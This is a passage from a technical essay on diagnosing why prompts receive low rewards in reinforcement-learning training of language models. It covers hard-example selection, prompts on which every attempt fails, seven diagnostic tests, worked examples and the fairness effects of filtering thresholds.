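The strongest case for keeping hard prompts comes from tasks with checkable answers. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, sampled five answers to each of 7,473 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and ranked the questions by pass rate. They trained models with GRPO on a tenth of the questions, chosen in four ways. The table shows the gain in accuracy on new questions, in percentage points.

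| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Every model improved most when trained on the hardest questions, apparently because its answers to them varied more. During training, 30 to 40 percent of the answer groups from the hardest set contained both right and wrong answers, compared with 4 to 8 percent from the easiest set. Across models, tasks and ways of choosing questions, this percentage accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.66).

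The result is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Training on the hardest questions beat training on a random selection by only 1 to 5 points, so the experiment mostly shows that training on easy questions is a waste. The evidence on harder tests is also weak. Only the version of Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest questions improved on a 15-problem competition, and its gain from 33.3 to 40.0 percent means it solved one more problem.

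Some of the questions classed as hard may not have been hard. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) reports 89.8 percent accuracy for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, and a model starting there could not gain the 34 points that Pikus and colleagues found. The model must have started much lower in their experiment, perhaps because it gave answers in the wrong form or ran out of space. If so, some low pass rates reflected formatting or length problems that training quickly fixed.

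#### Prompts with no success at all

Pikus and colleagues' method works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. If it always fails on a prompt, one approach is to look for a signal in the failures. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. They compared its failed answers on problems it later solved with its failed answers on problems it didn't.

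The researchers count how many plausible next tokens the model has at each point in an answer, then divide the average over the first fifth of the answer by the average over the whole answer. If the model has 1.8 plausible continuations on average early on and 1.2 overall, the ratio is 1.5. Failed answers to problems that the model later solved tended to have higher ratios, so the researchers penalized failures with higher ratios more, on the theory that the model can still change course in those cases. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points (three problems) on one 30-problem competition and 6.6 points (two problems) on another of the same size.

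Some of the jumps from unsolved to solved were probably luck. In the better of two training runs, about 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but about 116 went the other way. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so the all-fail label depends on the number of attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 percent would count as solved 47 percent of the time, so its label can change back and forth while the policy stays the same.

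A training signal isn't enough, either. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried rewarding individual steps on a task that the policy could not solve. The rewards were no longer all zero, but the policy didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model stabilised training, but the policy still didn't solve the task.

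A stronger model can supply correct answers to prompts where all of the student's answers fail. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) builds on a method in which a teacher model evaluates the student's own answers token by token. On all-fail prompts, this feedback is heavily negative, which discourages the student's answers without showing it better ones. The paper proposes adding correct teacher solutions for the student to imitate, but only on those prompts. Unlike the stronger model's responses in Xiao and colleagues' failed attempt, these solutions are known to be correct.

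Other methods try to get more successes out of the policy itself. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling for prompts that have stopped giving a signal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives harder prompts more weight. In its experiments on mazes and GSM8K, policies trained this way found at least one correct answer to more of the prompts than policies trained with GRPO.

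Discarding all-fail groups during training is simpler, but it wastes the compute used to generate the discarded answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids most of that waste by predicting each prompt's success rate before sampling and keeping the prompts with intermediate predicted rates.

All these methods use rewards that depend on verified correctness, so an answer that fails is usually wrong. An ordinary reward model may give low scores to ten good answers to the same prompt, so it is worth checking that the prompt is actually hard before using more computation on it.

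### Seven tests

A developer can start by reading the low-scoring prompts and a few responses, since missing attachments, fragments of film scripts and refusals are usually obvious. Testing every prompt would be too expensive, but the developer can sort them by topic or form and test a sample from each group.

**More samples and a stronger model.** Sampling more answers, or taking one from a stronger model, shows whether better answers exist. Several different models are better than one because, as Selvendran and Zhang point out, a single model's success rate reflects both the question's difficulty and that model's own biases. They generated training questions on which three solvers disagreed, and the resulting policy gained 1.3 points on competition mathematics and lost 0.6 on GSM8K. Two of the solvers were the same model at different sampling settings, so this was a modest test of using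 different models.

**An expert or checked answer** shows whether the reward model can recognise a good one. A majority vote among the policy's own answers is a poor substitute. In an earlier system that Selvendran and Zhang build on, the accuracy of majority answers fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds of training.

**A second reward model** should start from a different pretrained language model, so that the two share fewer mistakes. The developer should compare how the two models rank the answers and ignore how high or low the scores are.

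There are two ways to test a low-scoring prompt with a paraphrase. Rescoring the same responses with the reworded prompt isolates the reward model's reaction to the wording. Sampling new responses to the reworded prompt also shows whether the policy had misunderstood the original. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of every prompt in their benchmark, so that a reward model can't do well by handling only one wording.

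Two annotators are too few to detect a contested prompt, so it is better to use several. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer the other, two annotators will agree 52 percent of the time, but five will all agree only about 9 percent of the time.

**Distance from the training data.** A developer can compare the reward model's internal representations of the input with those of its training data, but reading a description of the data is sometimes enough. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations, and removed requests of fewer than five words, responses of fewer than ten words, and requests that depended on tools or outside documents. A one-word answer, or any answer in French, is therefore unfamiliar to their reward model.

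The table shows what each explanation predicts. These predictions are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections, and nobody appears to have run all seven tests on the same set of low-scoring prompts.

| Test | Arbitrary offset | Hard task | Defective prompt | Contested prompt | Blind spot | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | More answers as good as before | A better answer appears, unless the pass rate is zero | At best a lucky guess | Every answer has critics | Good answers appear but score low | The top scorer may be bad |
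| Stronger model's answer | Scores about the same | Better, and scores much higher | Little better | Still divides people | Good, but scores low | Good, with an unpredictable score |
| Expert or checked answer | Scores about the same | Scores far above the policy's | No good answer is possible | Experts differ | Scores no higher than bad answers | Unpredictable score |
| Second reward model | Different level, same order | Same order | Low scores again | Small gaps again | Different order, unless it has the same blind spot | Often a different order |
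| Paraphrase | Level may change, order doesn't | Little change | Helps only if it adds what was missing | Helps only if it states a preference | Little change if the error concerns the answers | Order may change |
| Several annotators | Answers are good | Answers are bad | Prompt is unclear | Split | Low-scoring answers are good | Any verdict |
| Distance from training data | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any | Large |

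Tests that involve people or verified answers separate the explanations best. The second-model test can't detect a blind spot that every available reward model shares. An error that lowers the score of every good answer, as with "Lima", looks just like an offset, but the distinction hardly matters because the prompt is fine either way.

### Four prompts with the same mean

Suppose a policy writes four responses to each prompt in a dataset. The prompts' mean rewards average 1.0, but four prompts have a mean reward of −1.0. A filter on the mean would treat those four alike. The advantages in this example come from the GRPO formula.

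| Prompt | Scores | Advantage of the top response | Score of a stronger model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat nine guests at a round table according to seven rules | −2.0, −1.8, −1.6, 1.4 | 1.72 | 2.6 |
| "Shorten the third paragraph but keep the joke" (with no text) | −1.1, −1.0, −1.0, −0.9 | 1.41 | −0.9 |
| Reply to a sister who asks what I thought of her novel, which I found dull | −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 | 1.34 | −0.5 |
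| Give the chemical symbol for tungsten and nothing else | −2.0, −1.9, −1.8, 1.7 | 1.73 | −1.9 |

For the seating plan, a short program shows that the three low-scoring answers break a rule and the fourth follows all seven rules. The stronger model's plan is also correct. The task is hard and the scores are accurate, so the developer should keep the prompt. If the pass rate is about one in four, 90 percent of groups of eight answers will contain both successes and failures.

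All four answers to the second prompt ask for the missing text, and so does the stronger model's answer. Once the developer pastes in a suitable article, new answers average 1.3, so the prompt was defective. Without the text, GRPO would train the policy on a 0.2-point difference between four answers that ask the same question.

Of five annotators comparing a frank reply to the sister with a kind one, three strongly prefer the frank reply and two the kind one. When the prompt adds that she is about to send the book to publishers and wants the truth, all five choose the frank reply. The original prompt is contested, which can explain why its scores are close together but not why they are lower than those of other prompts. The low scores may be due to an offset.

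Three of the four answers to a prompt about tungsten are just the letter W, and they get the three lowest scores. The fourth adds a paragraph on the origin of the name, which the user had ruled out, and scores 1.7. The stronger model also answers "W" and scores −1.9. The reward model has a blind spot here, and training on these scores would teach the policy to ignore the user's instruction.

The seating plan and the tungsten question have nearly identical scores and almost the same top advantage, so a filter that uses only the scores could not sensibly keep one and drop the other. Yet training on the seating plan would improve the policy, while training on the tungsten question would make it worse.

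### Actions for each cause

| Cause | What to do | When to drop the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary offset | Keep it, and compare scores only within the prompt | Not for this reason |
| Hard task | Keep it if the policy sometimes succeeds, otherwise postpone it or supply a correct solution | If it stays out of reach and uses up computation |
| Defective prompt | Add what is missing, or reward a request for clarification | If nobody can tell what the user wanted |
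| Contested prompt | Have several people label it, or state the preference in the prompt | If the label is arbitrary and nothing better is available |
| Blind spot | Retrain the reward model, or check the answers another way | Only from training with this reward model |
| Unfamiliar input | Collect human judgements on similar inputs | Only until the reward model has learned from them |

A developer can postpone a prompt instead of dropping it, because the policy may learn to solve it later. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* criticises lists of hard prompts that developers update only occasionally, since the policy keeps learning between updates. A developer who postpones prompts on which every attempt failed should try them again after each stage of training. The number of attempts should stay the same, because extra attempts alone can make a prompt look newly solvable.

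A developer who mistakes a hard prompt for a defective one may make it easier while trying to repair it, so adding missing facts is safer than simplifying the request. Some defective prompts should stay as they are. Users will keep forgetting attachments, for example, and the policy should learn to ask for them.

More labels on a contested prompt help only if the developer keeps the individual judgements, because reducing five votes to one winner hides the disagreement again. If the developer wants a particular policy, such as balance on political questions, writing it down as a rule is more honest than relying on a narrow majority of whoever happened to be annotating.

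Fixing a blind spot can be simple. For example, a one-line program can check that the answer about tungsten is "W". For errors that a simple program can't catch, the developer can add pairs in which the good but low-scoring answer is the chosen response and then retrain the reward model. Unfamiliar inputs usually need broader data, because a few corrected pairs in Bodo won't teach a reward model to judge Bodo in general. Until better data exist, scores on such inputs, whether high or low, are a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a prompt.

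### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Losing a good prompt usually does little harm. Yu et al. and Xiao et al. each discarded most of their prompts, and their policies still improved. With so much data, removing some good prompts by mistake is acceptable if the mistakes fall evenly across topics and users.

Training on reversed scores is worse, because it actively teaches the policy the wrong thing. Suppose that keeping a prompt with correctly ranked answers brings a benefit of 1, and keeping one with reversed answers does damage of 3. Keeping a group of prompts pays only if fewer than a quarter of them are reversed. (The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

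The most harmful error is probably to conclude that a prompt is hard when the reward model is scoring its answers incorrectly. The usual treatment for a hard prompt is to sample more answers and train on the highest-scoring ones. If the scores are wrong, sampling more answers creates more chances for a bad one to score highest.

#### Whose prompts disappear

A fixed threshold will probably make more mistakes on some kinds of prompts than on others. Yu and colleagues' filter on reward gaps tended to remove questions about coding, software and other technical subjects. Their full method also removed many requests for very short replies and every prompt labelled unsafe, including any that were actually harmless.

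Longer prompts are also at risk of being removed, because reward models tend to score them lower, as described in the section on comparing scores between prompts. Suppose longer prompts score 0.4 standard deviations lower than shorter ones with equally good answers. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that removes 25 percent of the shorter prompts would remove about 39 percent of the longer ones. People who explain their situation in detail would lose a larger share of their prompts than people who write one line.

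For language, the direction of the bias is less obvious. Based on the earlier results on dialect and translation, a threshold could remove too many prompts from speakers of African American Language and, in a multilingual dataset, too many from English speakers in general. The effect depends on how well the policy answers each group's prompts, which those tests didn't measure.

Benchmarks may not reveal the loss, because their developers often exclude the same users. Zhou and Li's first filter removed 1,276 of 5,551 candidate prompts because they were not in English or specified a persona. Yu and colleagues excluded non-English prompts from WildChat before calculating any scores. A policy can improve on such a benchmark while getting worse for people whose requests were in neither the training data nor the benchmark.

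A developer can limit the damage by filtering within groups, as Shen and colleagues do when they normalise scores by domain. Skipping prompts without a gradient also changes the mix of tasks in training, because the share of such prompts varies drastically between tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) attributes this finding to the developers of an earlier method, MT-GRPO, which preserves the intended mix.

Filtering within groups assumes that each group contains about the same share of bad prompts. If half the prompts in one topic are fragments of film scripts, removing a quarter of every topic will leave many of the fragments in and remove good prompts from other topics. Checking 50 removed prompts from each large group would show where the threshold is wrong. A person could read every prompt in a small group, such as the few hundred in one minority language.
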